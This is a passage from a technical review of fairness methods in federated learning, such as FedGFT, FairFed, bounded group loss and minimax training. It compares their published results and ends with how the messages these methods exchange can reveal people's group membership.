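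G = Σ_k p_k G_k = P(accepted | woman) − P(accepted | man).

Department A accepts 18 women and 2 men out of 100 applicants. Women and men each make up half of all applicants to the college, so the department's term is 0.18/0.5 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.32. Department B accepts 8 women and 72 men, so its term is 0.08/0.5 − 0.72/0.5 = −1.28. The departments are equally large, so the terms average −0.48, which is the college's acceptance rate for women (26%) minus its rate for men (74%).

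Neither term is a local gap, since both local gaps are zero. A local gap divides a department's accepted women by the women who applied there, and fractions with different denominators do not average to the overall rate. FedGFT divides by the global shares, so all the terms are on the same scale. The method works for any measure whose denominators do not depend on the model, including statistical parity and equal opportunity. It does not work for calibration, because those denominators change with the model. In lending, calibration means that approved applicants repay equally often in each group, and the model determines how many applicants are approved.

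Each client trains on the objective

F_k(θ) + λ C G_k(θ),

where F_k is its average loss, as before, and C is a number that the server works out from the global gap. If the penalty is the absolute gap |G|, then C is the sign of G. If the penalty is G², then C is 2G. For the admissions table these are −1 and −0.96. To get a smooth objective, each client replaces the model's decision with its predicted probability of acceptance.

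A client needs C, b and d to compute this objective, so the server has to broadcast them with the model. The shares b and d stay fixed during training, but the server has to update C each round from the clients' latest terms. It needs only the sum of those terms, which secure aggregation can provide.

C = −1 pushes both departments to accept more women and fewer men, although neither currently treats women and men differently. Suppose Department A has 20 places and Department B has 80. Even if A admitted only women and B admitted all ten women who applied, the college would accept 30 women and 70 men. The gap comes from how selective the departments are, so it can close only if A accepts more people or B accepts fewer. Whether a college should want that depends on why its departments differ, which cannot be determined from the table.

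The absolute penalty pushes as hard on a small gap as on a large one, so the gap can swing back and forth around zero. The squared penalty weakens as the gap closes. Wang and colleagues tested both on criminal records and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy or gap, but training was much steadier with the squared penalty, which they recommend. Their proof that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero assumes a smooth objective and one local step per round. It does not cover their main experiments, which used the absolute penalty and a full pass over each client's data in every round.

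### FedGFT compared with local reweighing

Wang and colleagues tested FedGFT with ten clients on three datasets. The task in Adult is to predict from census records whether someone's income is high, and the groups are white and non-white people. The task in COMPAS is to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and in CelebA it is to tell whether a celebrity is smiling. The groups in both are defined by gender in these tests. The main local alternative is reweighing, in which each client weights its records to balance the groups in its own data. The table gives averages over 20 runs for the most uneven of three ways to divide the records among clients.

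| Dataset and method | Accuracy (%) | Statistical parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, FedAvg | 79.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Adult, local reweighing | 79.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Adult, FedGFT | 80.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS, FedAvg | 57.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| COMPAS, local reweighing | 57.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| COMPAS, FedGFT | 56.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| CelebA, FedAvg | 91.4 | 14.7 | 7.5 |
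| CelebA, local reweighing | 91.9 | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| CelebA, FedGFT | 88.9 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

On Adult, FedGFT nearly closed both gaps with no visible loss of accuracy. The COMPAS models were so weak that their small gaps mean little. On CelebA, local reweighing had a smaller equal opportunity gap than FedGFT in all three divisions of the data: 1.3 points against 1.7 in the most uneven, 0.4 against 0.7 in the middle one and 0.2 against 0.3 in the most even. These differences are within the standard errors that Wang and colleagues report for FedGFT, but reweighing was also one to three points more accurate. Reweighing hardly changed the statistical parity gap, which only FedGFT reduced.

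The comparison does not isolate the benefit of a global penalty. When the data were divided most evenly, the clients' data were nearly alike, so local and global gaps should have been nearly equal and a good local penalty should have worked. Yet local reweighing left a statistical parity gap of 2.9 points on Adult, against 0.6 for FedGFT, and raised the equal opportunity gap from 3.3 points to 6.5. This is probably because reweighing only balances the data, whereas FedGFT penalises the chosen fairness measure. A local penalty on the same measure would have been a fairer comparison.

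FedGFT also works when each client has records from only one group, so that no local gap exists. On COMPAS with clients split this way, the statistical parity gap was 2.8 points at λ = 10 and 0.9 at λ = 100. But accuracy fell from 62.5% to 53.0%, close to guessing, so the further reduction in the gap was worth little. On clients with mixed data, FedAvg had a gap of 8.0 points, and FedGFT reached 0.4 points with 65.0% accuracy.

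### Comparing whole distributions of scores

FedGFT's smoothed term compares the groups' average scores. Suppose a model gives every woman a score of 0.5, half the men 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The averages are equal, so the term is zero, but a lender that approves scores above 0.6 would approve half the men and no women. Rychener and colleagues therefore penalise differences between the groups' whole score distributions.

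They first prove that such a penalty on all clients' data is never a weighted sum of the penalties computed at each client. For example, two equally large clients each have as many women as men. The model scores women 0.8 and men 0.3 at the first client, and the reverse at the second. Over both clients, half of each group scores 0.8 and half scores 0.3, so the two groups' score distributions are identical and the global penalty is zero. Within each client the distributions differ, so both local penalties are positive and a weighted average of them cannot be zero. The proof requires only that the penalty is zero when two distributions are equal and positive when they are not.

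This does not contradict FedGFT, because FedGFT's terms can be negative and so are not local penalties. In the two-client example, they are 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly average to zero. FedGFT takes the absolute value or the square only after averaging the terms, and the clients learn the result through C. For their own measures, Wang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility, that no fixed weighted sum of local gaps always equals the global gap. Measures based on averages are also easier to split across clients, because the average over all clients is a weighted average of the clients' averages. Rychener and colleagues accept this, but consider such measures too simple for some uses.

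Their penalty is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

D² = E[κ(u, u′)] + E[κ(v, v′)] − 2 E[κ(u, v)].

Here u and u′ are the scores of two randomly chosen women, v and v′ are those of two randomly chosen men, and κ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. D² is zero if scores within a group are no more alike than scores from different groups. The experiments use a kernel based on distance. Up to a constant factor, D² is then twice the average distance between a woman's score and a man's, minus both the average distance between two women's scores and the average distance between two men's. In the lending example, the penalty is 0.8 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.4, even though the two groups have equal average scores.

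### Shared samples of predictions

To compute the gradient of D², a client would need everyone's scores, including those at other clients. The method replaces them with a sample, which Rychener and colleagues call function tracking. A round then has these steps:

1. The server assembles two lists, Y₀ and Y₁, with the current model's scores for a random sample of people from each group.
2. It sends both lists to the selected clients along with the model.
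3. For any score s, a client can compute T(s), the average similarity of s to the scores in Y₀ minus its average similarity to those in Y₁.
4. The client takes several gradient steps on its usual loss plus λ f_k, and the server averages the resulting models.

The extra term is

f_k = 2 [ (q₀ₖ / q₀) · (average T over the client's group 0) − (q₁ₖ / q₁) · (average T over its group 1) ],

where q₀ₖ is group 0's share of client k's data and q₀ is its share of all data, and likewise for group 1. For women and men in Department A, the two ratios would be 1.8 and 0.2. They do the same job as FedGFT's division by the global shares. Since T is high where group 0's scores are common, lowering f_k moves group 0's scores towards those of group 1 and the other way round.

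On average, the weighted sum of the clients' terms has the same gradient as D² for the model that produced the lists. This is compatible with the impossibility proof because each term includes scores from other clients. After a few local steps the lists are out of date and the gradient is slightly wrong, but new lists in the next round stop the error from accumulating. Rychener and colleagues prove that, even with several local steps per round, the average squared gradient of the objective shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is now the number of rounds. The two lists of 100 numbers add little to a message that already contains a whole model. However, the lists contain people's scores sorted by group, and the server also needs each client's group shares.

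Clients can protect the shared scores by adding random noise ξ to each one. On average, the result is the same as without noise but with a different kernel, κ̃(x, y) = E[κ(x, y + ξ)]. For example, a Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 amount to a Gaussian kernel with a width of about 0.32. The penalty becomes less sensitive to small differences between the distributions, but it still measures a distance between them. This equivalence holds only on average, and a single noisy list still makes each gradient less accurate. It also requires a bounded kernel that depends only on the difference between two scores, which excludes the distance-based kernel used in the experiments.

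### Results of function tracking

The first experiment used artificial data that favour a global penalty. Each of ten clients has 200 records, half from each group. In odd-numbered clients, most people in one group have a positive outcome, and in even-numbered clients, most people in the other group do. A perfectly accurate rule approves both groups at the same overall rate, so fairness and accuracy do not conflict globally. Accordingly, function tracking reached a small global gap even at low λ and stayed accurate at high λ, much like a model trained on pooled data. A penalty on local gaps badly reduced accuracy and did not reliably reduce the global gap.

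But the perfectly accurate rule approves over 99.9% of one group and less than 0.1% of the other at every client. An employer using it would hire almost exclusively from one group. In this experiment, a rule that succeeds by the global measure is almost completely unequal by the local measure.

In the second experiment, the model predicts whether a US community's violent crime rate is above the national average. The Communities and Crime dataset covers 1,994 communities, split into two groups by whether their share of Black residents is above or below the median. Each state is a client. Function tracking gave better combinations of accuracy and global gap than the local penalty and came close to the results of training on pooled data. A minimax method that protects the worst-off client did not reduce the group gap.

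The third experiment used 5,278 COMPAS records, split among three clients by the defendants' ages, with race as the sensitive attribute. The local penalty did as well as function tracking at high accuracy but lost much accuracy once the gap fell below 10 points. Function tracking remained competitive with pooled training down to a gap of about 5 points.

With stronger regularisation, function tracking did worse on COMPAS, with lower accuracy and a larger gap. Rychener and colleagues attribute this to the random error in the lists, which is plausible because λ multiplies the error in the penalty's gradient along with the gradient itself. In a separate test of list sizes, they got poor results with 20 scores per group, especially at high λ, while 50 were enough. They did not tune the list size or the step size on COMPAS, so it is unclear how much tuning would help. Shorter or noisier lists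 would protect people better but would make the results at high λ worse.

### FairFed's alternative: reweighting clients

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, leave the training objective alone and change how the server averages the models. Each client reduces bias in its own data by any method it likes. The server then gives more weight to clients whose local gap is close to the global gap. If Δ_k is the distance between the two gaps at client k and Δ̄ is the average distance, client k's weight changes each round by the rule

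ω_k ← ω_k − β (Δ_k − Δ̄),

after which the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In this formula β sets the strength of the adjustment, and β = 0 gives FedAvg. If a client has only one group and thus no local gap, the rule compares its accuracy with the average accuracy instead. To measure the global gap, FairFed uses secure aggregation to sum the same kind of client terms as FedGFT.

Suppose three equally weighted clients have local gaps of −20, 0 and −40 points, the global gap is −20 points, and β = 1. The clients' distances from the global gap are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so their weights become 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27. The client with no gap loses as much weight as the one with the largest gap, because the rule favours gaps close to the global gap rather than small gaps. It relies on local debiasing to improve the models it favours. If the gaps stayed the same, the second and third clients' weights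 would reach zero after five rounds and then turn negative, because the published formula has no lower limit on weights. In the admissions example, both departments are equally far from the global gap, so the rule changes nothing.

Ezzeldin and colleagues nevertheless obtained good results on Adult, this time with gender as the sensitive attribute. When they divided the groups very unevenly among clients, FairFed with local reweighing reduced the equal opportunity gap from 17.4 points to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. The best purely local method had a gap of 5.2 points in the opposite direction. When the clients were nearly alike, FairFed had a gap of 1.3 points and the best local method 1.4. On COMPAS, in the uneven case, FairFed with reweighing reduced the gap only from 6.5 points to 5.7.

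The improvement was modest on naturally divided data. Ezzeldin and colleagues predicted the incomes of 1.66 million Americans, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as clients. White people make up 26% of the records in Hawaii and 96% in Vermont. Local reweighing slightly increased the equal opportunity gap between white and non-white people, from 6.2 to 6.6 points, and FairFed reduced it to 5.0. In a second test, on hospital nurses' stress levels, the gap between women and men fell from 19.9 points to 0.4. But the model was only 55.6% accurate, and a model that always predicted the more common answer would have no gap and be about 53% accurate.

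Comparisons by other researchers are mixed. Rychener and colleagues combined FairFed with a local MMD penalty and found that it did about as well as function tracking on Communities and Crime but worse on COMPAS and on the artificial data. Wang and colleagues found that FairFed left larger gaps than FedGFT in every setting and was hardly better than FedAvg on CelebA. But they used an exponential version of the weighting rule, so their results may not apply to the rule above.

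### The cost of closing both gaps

A hospital network may need to treat groups equally both overall and within each hospital. The admissions table shows why doing both can lead to worse decisions. If Department A accepts a share x of both women and men and Department B accepts a share y of both, the college accepts 0.9x + 0.1y of women and 0.1x + 0.9y of men. These are equal only when x = y, so having no gap at either level would require both departments to accept the same share of applicants, regardless of how well qualified those applicants are. The two requirements would not conflict if the departments had the same mix of women and men.

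Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, estimate how much such requirements reduce accuracy. They train an ordinary FedAvg model, collect each client's counts of true outcomes and correct predictions by group, and solve a linear program for the most accurate predictions that satisfy chosen limits on both gaps. One dataset concerns public health insurance in the 50 US states, with white and non-white people as the groups. The other contains 10,000 images of skin conditions, which they split into five clients by patient age and group by gender.

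| Data and requirement | Average local gap (points) | Global gap (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, none (FedAvg) | 10.3 | 6.2 | 77.8 |
| Insurance, global only | 16.3 | 0.1 | 76.6 |
| Insurance, local only | 4.8 | 2.0 | 76.5 |
| Insurance, both | 4.1 | 0.1 | 76.4 |
| Skin images, none (FedAvg) | 42.1 | 19.8 | 75.4 |
| Skin images, global only | 24.1 | 4.8 | 74.9 |
| Skin images, local only | 11.6 | 16.1 | 69.5 |
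| Skin images, both | 11.3 | 5.6 | 69.4 |

For the insurance data, the gap is the equal opportunity gap. For the skin images, it is the largest difference between the sexes in the share of correct diagnoses for any of four conditions. On the insurance data, closing only the global gap increased the average local gap by more than half, while closing both reduced accuracy hardly more than closing one. On the skin images, the local requirement caused nearly all of the six-point loss in accuracy. The local gaps also stayed well above the linear program's one-point limit, probably because each client has few patients per condition and sex, so counts from its training data don't generalise well to new patients.

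Duan and colleagues then varied how unevenly women were spread over the five skin-image clients. Reducing both the local and global gaps from 30 to 5 points lowered accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value when every client had 40% women, 7.9% when the share ranged from 20% to 60%, and 8.1% when it ranged from 10% to 90%. With the local gap held at 5 points, reducing the global gap from 30 to 5 points did not lower accuracy in the first case, but lowered it by 0.4% in the second and 2.5% in the third. This fits the admissions example, where the conflict also comes from the different mixes.

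These losses may be larger than necessary, because the linear program uses a simplified description of what the model can achieve. The method meets the limits by replacing some of the model's predictions with randomly chosen ones, at rates that depend on the patient's group and hospital. For skin disease, some patients would therefore receive a diagnosis that ignores their image, which is a literal form of levelling down. The method also requires each patient's group to be known at the time of diagnosis.

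The training-time version of *FedFACT* avoids the last requirement. It sets separate limits on the global gap and on each client's gap, and converts them into penalties that vary by type of error, client and group. Each client gets its own classifier, which combines a shared model with a local one and does not use the sensitive attribute as an input. Separate classifiers allow hospitals to differ in ways that a single model cannot, but they would not resolve the conflict in the admissions table, where each department could already choose its own acceptance rate.

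## Setting a limit on the gap or on a group's loss

A hospital board can decide that a gap of more than five points between groups is unacceptable, but nobody knows in advance which λ will keep the gap within that limit. Setting λ too high can also ruin accuracy, as it did in one of Wang and colleagues' tests. Developers usually train with several values and keep the best result. In federated learning, each attempt requires another series of rounds with the same clients and another set of group statistics sent to the server.

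The alternative is to choose a limit τ on the gap and let training determine the weight. Training then minimises F(θ) subject to the gap being at most τ.

### A weight that rises while the limit is broken

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that changes during training according to how far the model is from meeting a condition. After each round, the server applies the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (gap − τ)),

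where η is a step size. For example, start from the earlier model with a loss of 0.20 for the majority and 0.60 for the minority, and set τ = 0.10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0. Suppose the losses then develop as follows.

| Round | Majority loss | Minority loss | Gap | Gap minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.058 |

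The weight λ rises in every round because the gap is still above the limit, but it rises more slowly as the gap shrinks. If the gap later drops to 0.08, λ falls by 0.002. Once training settles, either the gap equals the limit or the gap is smaller and λ is zero. The final λ also gives the rate at which loosening the limit would lower F. If it is 0.06, loosening the limit by 0.01 would lower F by about 0.0006.

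λ keeps rising until the gap reaches the limit. By then λ is often too high, so the gap can swing around the limit. A smaller step size reduces the swings but slows training. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues damp the swings in a method that also adds privacy noise.

*FedFair* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for organisations. It limits the difference between two groups' average losses, counting only people with the same true outcome, such as earning over $50,000. In each round, every client sends its own gap, the gradient of that gap and the gradient of its ordinary loss. With logistic regression, the method reduced the equal opportunity gap on Adult from 17 points under FedAvg to 3, while accuracy stayed at 83%. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 21 points to 5 and accuracy from 68% to 67%.

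However, the server estimates the overall gap by averaging the clients' gaps. This works if the clients have similar data, as they did in these experiments because Chu and colleagues divided the records at random. In the college admissions example, the departments' gaps average zero, so the multiplier would never rise.

The limit also needed tuning. The best balance of accuracy and fairness came with a limit of 0.10 on Adult and 0.0001 on COMPAS, but the remaining gap was larger on COMPAS, even though its limit was much stricter. A designer cannot infer the reported gap from the limit, because the limit applies to losses on the training data and the gap is a difference in error rates on new data.

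### Bounded group loss

A limit on the gap still allows levelling down, because raising the majority's loss helps to meet it. Hu, Wu and Smith (2022), in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, limit the loss of each group instead:

L_g(θ) ≤ ζ for every group g.

Raising one group's loss can narrow the gap, but it does not help to meet a limit on each group's loss. Such a limit resembles the minimum standard that Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to equality. It is also easier to optimise under than a limit on the gap. If the groups' losses are convex, any sum of them with non-negative weights is also convex, but the difference between two of them may not be.

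Training looks for the θ that minimises, and the multipliers that maximise,

F(θ) + Σ_g λ_g (L_g(θ) − ζ),

where no λ_g is negative and together they add up to at most B. The algorithm alternates between the model and the multipliers:

1. The server keeps a score s_g for each group, starting at zero, and sets λ_g = B · exp(s_g) / (1 + Σ_h exp(s_h)).
2. The clients train for a block of FedAvg rounds with these multipliers fixed. Each client adds its share of the weighted group losses to its own loss.
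3. Along with its model update, each client sends one number per group. This is the sum of its losses on that group's records, divided by the group's size over all clients, minus ζ/K, where K is the number of clients.
4. The server adds up these numbers, which gives L_g − ζ, and changes each score in proportion to the total.

With B = 10 and two groups, both multipliers start at 3.3. If the minority's loss is 0.20 above the limit and the majority's is 0.10 below it, then with a step size of 5 the scores become 1 and −0.5, and the multipliers become 6.3 and 1.4. If both groups stay below the limit, both multipliers shrink towards zero and training becomes FedAvg.

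A client with no records from a group sends exactly −ζ/K for that group. A phone that holds only one person's data would therefore reveal that person's group. Hu and colleagues have organisations in mind as clients, and they leave the privacy risks of these extra messages to future work.

The algorithm returns the average of all the models it passed through. If some model meets every limit, then the returned model exceeds no limit on the training data by more than

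(M + 2ν) / B,

where M is the largest value F can take and ν measures how far training is from an exact solution. The reason is that the multipliers could put their whole weight B on the worst violation. A large violation would then cost more than switching to the model that meets the limits. With M = 1 and ν = 0.05, the excess is at most 0.11 for B = 10 and 0.011 for B = 100. But a larger B requires more updates of the multipliers, and the convergence proof assumes strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks. For new people there is also sampling error, which is largest for the smallest groups.

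In the 2024 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues use census data to predict whether people are employed, with the 50 states as clients and two racial groups.

| Method | Group 1, accuracy (%) | Group 2, accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 76.0 | 73.8 | 2.2 |
| FairFed | 75.3 | 73.9 | 1.5 |
| FedFair | 73.0 | 72.6 | 0.4 |
| Bounded group loss | 76.4 | 74.7 | 1.6 |

FedFair nearly closed the gap but made the model worse for both groups. Bounded group loss left a larger gap but was more accurate for both. On CelebA, bounded group loss raised the worse-off group's accuracy by 0.3 points over FedAvg. In a third test, on crime rates, its improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

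These results depend on careful tuning. Hu and colleagues report the worse-off group's accuracy on the employment data for 35 combinations of B and ζ. It ranges from 67.7% to 74.7%, and only seven combinations beat FedAvg's 73.8%, one of them by a hundredth of a point. Hu and colleagues recommend setting ζ close to the final model's highest group loss, which the designer doesn't know before training.

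The worst results are hard to attribute to the limit. A logistic model that gives everyone a 50% chance of being employed has a loss of 0.69, which is already below a limit of 0.9. That limit should therefore hardly matter, and the method should behave like FedAvg. Yet at ζ = 0.9 the worse-off group's accuracy was between 68.1% and 72.5%. Averaging in the poor models from early in training may be one cause.

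### Minimax training

Minimax training needs no limit, because it simply makes the highest loss as low as possible. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, arrived at it from a different problem. The people who use a model may not resemble the mix of people who supplied the training data, so they look for a model that does well on any mix:

min over θ of max over λ of Σ_k λ_k L_k(θ),

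where the weights λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. The worst mix puts all the weight on whichever part of the data has the highest loss. These parts can be clients, clusters of clients or demographic groups. After each step on the model, the algorithm raises every weight in proportion to its loss and then adjusts the weights so that they add up to 1 again. For example, with equal weights, losses of 0.3 and 0.8 and a step size of 0.2, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55.

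The usual objection is that this is too pessimistic. An example from a proof by Mohri and colleagues can illustrate the objection. All outcomes at client A and half of those at client B are positive. The model has no information to tell people apart, so it can only predict the same probability for everyone. The row with a limit is not part of their original example and was added here.

| Training objective | Predicted probability | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss |
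|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Average loss, with a limit of 0.72 per client | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Minimax | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Minimax training lowers B's loss by 0.14 but more than doubles A's. With a limit of 0.72, B's loss is nearly the same as under minimax training and A's is much lower, so most of the increase in A's loss under minimax training does little for B.

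Mohri and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Adult, which they split into 413 people with a doctorate and 32,148 without. Minimax training raised accuracy for people with a doctorate from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. In a population of the same size and mix, that means about eight more correct predictions for the first group and about 650 fewer for the second. For a language model trained on documents and conversations, minimax training lowered the worse of the two perplexities (a measure of prediction error) from 97 to 86 but raised the overall perplexity from 68 to 80. The worst class and the average both improved only on pictures of clothing, where the differences were within the spread between runs.

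Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested FedMinMax, which applies minimax training to demographic groups, on the employment data. Its accuracy was 74.8% and 74.2% for the two groups, so the worse-off group gained 0.4 points over FedAvg and the other group lost 1.2. Bounded group loss was more accurate for both. Agnostic federated learning reached only 67.3% for the worse-off group, well below FedAvg. If it treated each client as one part of the data, it protected the worst-off state, and there was no reason to expect it to help the worse-off racial group.

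Minimax training is most pessimistic when there are many small clients, because one phone with mislabelled data could then determine the whole model. For such cases, Mohri and colleagues recommend grouping clients into clusters and propose an extra term that keeps the weights close to each part's share of the data. Minimax training is still a reasonable choice when there are few groups, each has plenty of data and nobody can say what loss would be acceptable.

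### Separate limits for the whole population and for each client

*FedFACT* uses multipliers to enforce its limits on the global gap and on each client's gap. The server keeps the multipliers for the global limit, and each client keeps the multipliers for its own limit. In each round, a client measures how much its predictions contribute to the global gap and sends the server that figure with its model update. The server sums the contributions, updates the global multipliers and sends them back. Each client then uses both sets of multipliers to calculate its penalties for errors.

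A second version leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its predicted probabilities. The clients and server then exchange only information about the multipliers, but each person's group must be known when the decision is made. The table shows statistical parity gaps averaged over five runs, with race as the sensitive attribute in COMPAS and gender in Adult. The local gap is the worst client's gap.

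| Data and method | Accuracy (%) | Global gap (points) | Local gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, FedAvg | 69.7 | 27.7 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS, limits during training | 61.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| COMPAS, limits after training | 67.3 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Adult, FedAvg | 84.5 | 17.7 | 23.1 |
| Adult, limits during training | 82.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Adult, limits after training | 82.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Adjusting the finished model reduced accuracy much less on COMPAS. On Adult, both versions had smaller gaps and higher accuracy than the five other fairness methods in the comparison.

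The limits do not precisely control the gap, though. According to the text, both limits were one point in these tests, but a second table lists the same figures under limits of zero. Most of the gaps exceed both values. When the global limit rose from zero to four points with the local limit at zero, the training-time version's global gap rose from 4.1 to 6.0 points on COMPAS and from 0.1 to 1.4 on Adult.

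*FedFACT* attributes the mismatch to small samples, which is plausible for COMPAS. The cap on the multipliers may also contribute. As with bounded group loss, the guarantee allows the gap to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the cap grows. With the cap of 5 used in the experiments, that amount is 20 points, even before sampling error.

### Tuning, stability and group statistics

| Approach | What the designer must choose | How the weights behave | Group statistics the server uses |
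|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | λ | λ is constant, but its effect can reverse when the groups swap rank | The global gap or each group's average loss, every round |
| Limit on the gap | Limit and multiplier step size | Rise while the limit is broken and can overshoot | The gap or each client's contribution to it, every round |
| Limit on each group's loss | ζ, B and multiplier step size | Rise for groups above the limit, up to a total of B | Each group's loss, once per block of rounds |
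| Minimax | The groups and the weights' step size | Move towards the group with the highest loss | Each group's average loss, every round |

Limits are easier to explain than λ, but in the experiments they still had to be tuned. For the employment data, Hu and colleagues searched a grid of 60 pairs of B and ζ. A fixed penalty has only one number to tune, and minimax training requires the least tuning of the three.

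Multipliers are less sensitive to noisy measurements than a rank-based rule such as GIFAIR-FL's. A multiplier adds up small changes over many rounds, so errors in single rounds partly cancel out, while one wrong ranking can reverse the weights at once. The server can also keep global multipliers between rounds when phones take part only once, but *FedFACT* needs clients to keep their own multipliers and local models as well, which suits hospitals but not phones.

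All of these approaches need at least one total for each group or a gap calculated from such totals, and most also need the groups' sizes. In the published algorithm for bounded group loss, clients send their group losses in every round, but the server uses only those sent at the end of each block, so clients could skip the other reports without changing the result.

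## What the server can learn about group membership

In several published algorithms, each client sends its own group statistics to the server. These statistics reveal more about group membership when they cover fewer people.

### A phone with one owner

A phone that sends a loss with a group label reveals its owner's group. Using a separate slot for each group instead of a label also reveals it, because only one slot is filled. For example, a phone with 240 records reports the counts (0, 240), and if it sends a gradient for each group, one of the two is all zeros.

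FedGFT, by Wang and colleagues, splits the global gap into one term per client. It reveals just as much, even though it has no slots. Suppose half of all records belong to women and the model gives a phone's owner an 80% chance of acceptance. The phone's term is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the owner is a woman and −1.6 if the owner is a man, so the server can tell the owner's sex from the sign.

The table applies the same reasoning to the other messages. It follows from how the protocols work and does not come from attack experiments.

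| What the server sees | Phone with one owner | Hospital with many patients |
|---|---|---|
| List of each client's group | The owner's group | A label for the hospital as a whole |
| Number of records per group | The owner's group | The mix of patients |
| Loss or gradient per group | The owner's group | How well the model works for each group there |
| Signed contribution to the global gap | The owner's group | A blend of the patient mix and the model's decisions |
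| Local fairness score | Little, since one person has no gap | The local gap, and sometimes the size of a small group |
| Prediction filed by group | The owner's group | The group of an unnamed patient |
| Client's weight in training | The owner's group, if the weight depends on it | How the hospital compares with the others |
| Decision to take part in a round | A clue to the owner's group, if fairness affects the decision | A clue to the mix of patients |

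### Reports from hospitals

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) measures the statistical parity gap from four counts per institution, the numbers of positive and negative predictions in each of two groups. Anyone who can read these counts learns the institution's group mix. For example, a hospital with 30 positive and 270 negative predictions in one group, and 2 positive and 8 negative in the other, has 300 patients from the first group and 10 from the second.

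A local fairness score combines such counts into one number, but it can still expose a small group. If only three patients in a group have the disease, the group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A local gap that repeatedly jumps by about 33 points between rounds therefore suggests that a group has only three patients with the disease.

Weights can also reveal information about clients. Under GIFAIR-FL, clients in the same group with equal amounts of data get the same multiplier, so anyone who sees all the multipliers can sort these clients by group. In FairFed, a client whose weight falls has a local gap unusually far from the global one.

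The list of participants alone can reveal group membership. *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, 2025) discusses a method by Zhang and colleagues in which a client's participation depends on how unfair the current model is and on whether the client's data would make it fairer, so taking part leaks information about that data. If the model currently works worse for women and a phone joins because its data would help correct this, its owner is probably a woman. Encrypting the phone's message would not prevent this leak, because the server would still see which phones take part.

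### What the published safeguards protect

A client in GIFAIR-FL can sometimes work out its group's rank by comparing the values it receives in different rounds, even when there are more than two groups and the sign alone does not settle the ranking. Yue and colleagues state that the client cannot obtain any information about its group's size or rank because it receives only the product λ r_k / (p_k |A|), but this is too strong. The client's data share and its group's size stay the same during training, so the product changes only when the rank does. With four groups, r_k can be 3, 1, −1 or −3. A client that receives 0.6 in one round and 0.2 in another can therefore work out that its group had the highest loss in the first of these rounds and the second-highest in the other. The server knows the ranks because it computes them.

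Rychener and colleagues' method requires the number of records each client has from each group, and they call exchanging such sample sizes "generally uncontroversial". That is reasonable for large hospitals or banks. But they also describe the method as compatible with cross-device training, where a client may be a phone with one owner, and the phone's sample sizes reveal that owner's group.

The noise added to the shared predictions does not hide which group's list a prediction is in. Suppose a phone submits a score of 0.70 for group 1's list and the noise turns it into 0.52. The noise hides the exact score from the server, but the choice of list still reveals that the phone's owner is in group 1. Hiding group membership requires protecting the choice of list as well as the score. The problem is smaller for a hospital that submits scores from many unnamed patients.

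### Working backwards from reported gaps

A server that receives only the gap over all clients' data avoids most of these problems. But a series of exact gaps can still reveal individual labels to someone who knows enough about the people concerned.

*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) considers a lender whose model developers are not allowed to see applicants' race. A compliance team has the race data and gives the developers only the statistical parity gap for each model they submit. The developers know everything else about the people in the test data, including each model's decision for each person.

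Suppose the test data contain 90 White and 10 Black applicants, and the gap is the White approval rate minus the Black approval rate. Two models make identical decisions except that the second approves one more person. The gap rises by 1.1 percentage points (1/90) if that person is White and falls by 10 points (1/10) if that person is Black. Comparing the two models' gaps therefore reveals the person's race, and because the models are about equally accurate, neither need look suspicious.

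Every further model gives another equation with the same 100 unknown labels, so 100 sufficiently different models determine all of them. Fewer models are enough when one group is small, because the developers then only have to find the few people in it. Hamman and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows in proportion to N₀ log(n/N₀), where n is the number of people and N₀ is the size of the smaller group.

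Recovering group labels from performance gaps was tested on White and Black people in the Adult dataset, 10.4% of whom were Black. The test used a model trained to predict income and variants of it made by randomly shifting each predicted probability by up to 0.1. The recovery rate is the average of the two groups' shares of correctly identified people, so guessing gives about 50%. For 100 people, the rate was 63% with 25 gaps and 100% with 40. For 1,000 people, it was 79% with 300 gaps and 100% with 400.

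Reporting the gap without its sign does not prevent the attack. The developers can still divide people into two groups, and they can often tell which group is which from the groups' sizes. They can recover group membership from the equal opportunity gap only for people whose true outcome is positive.

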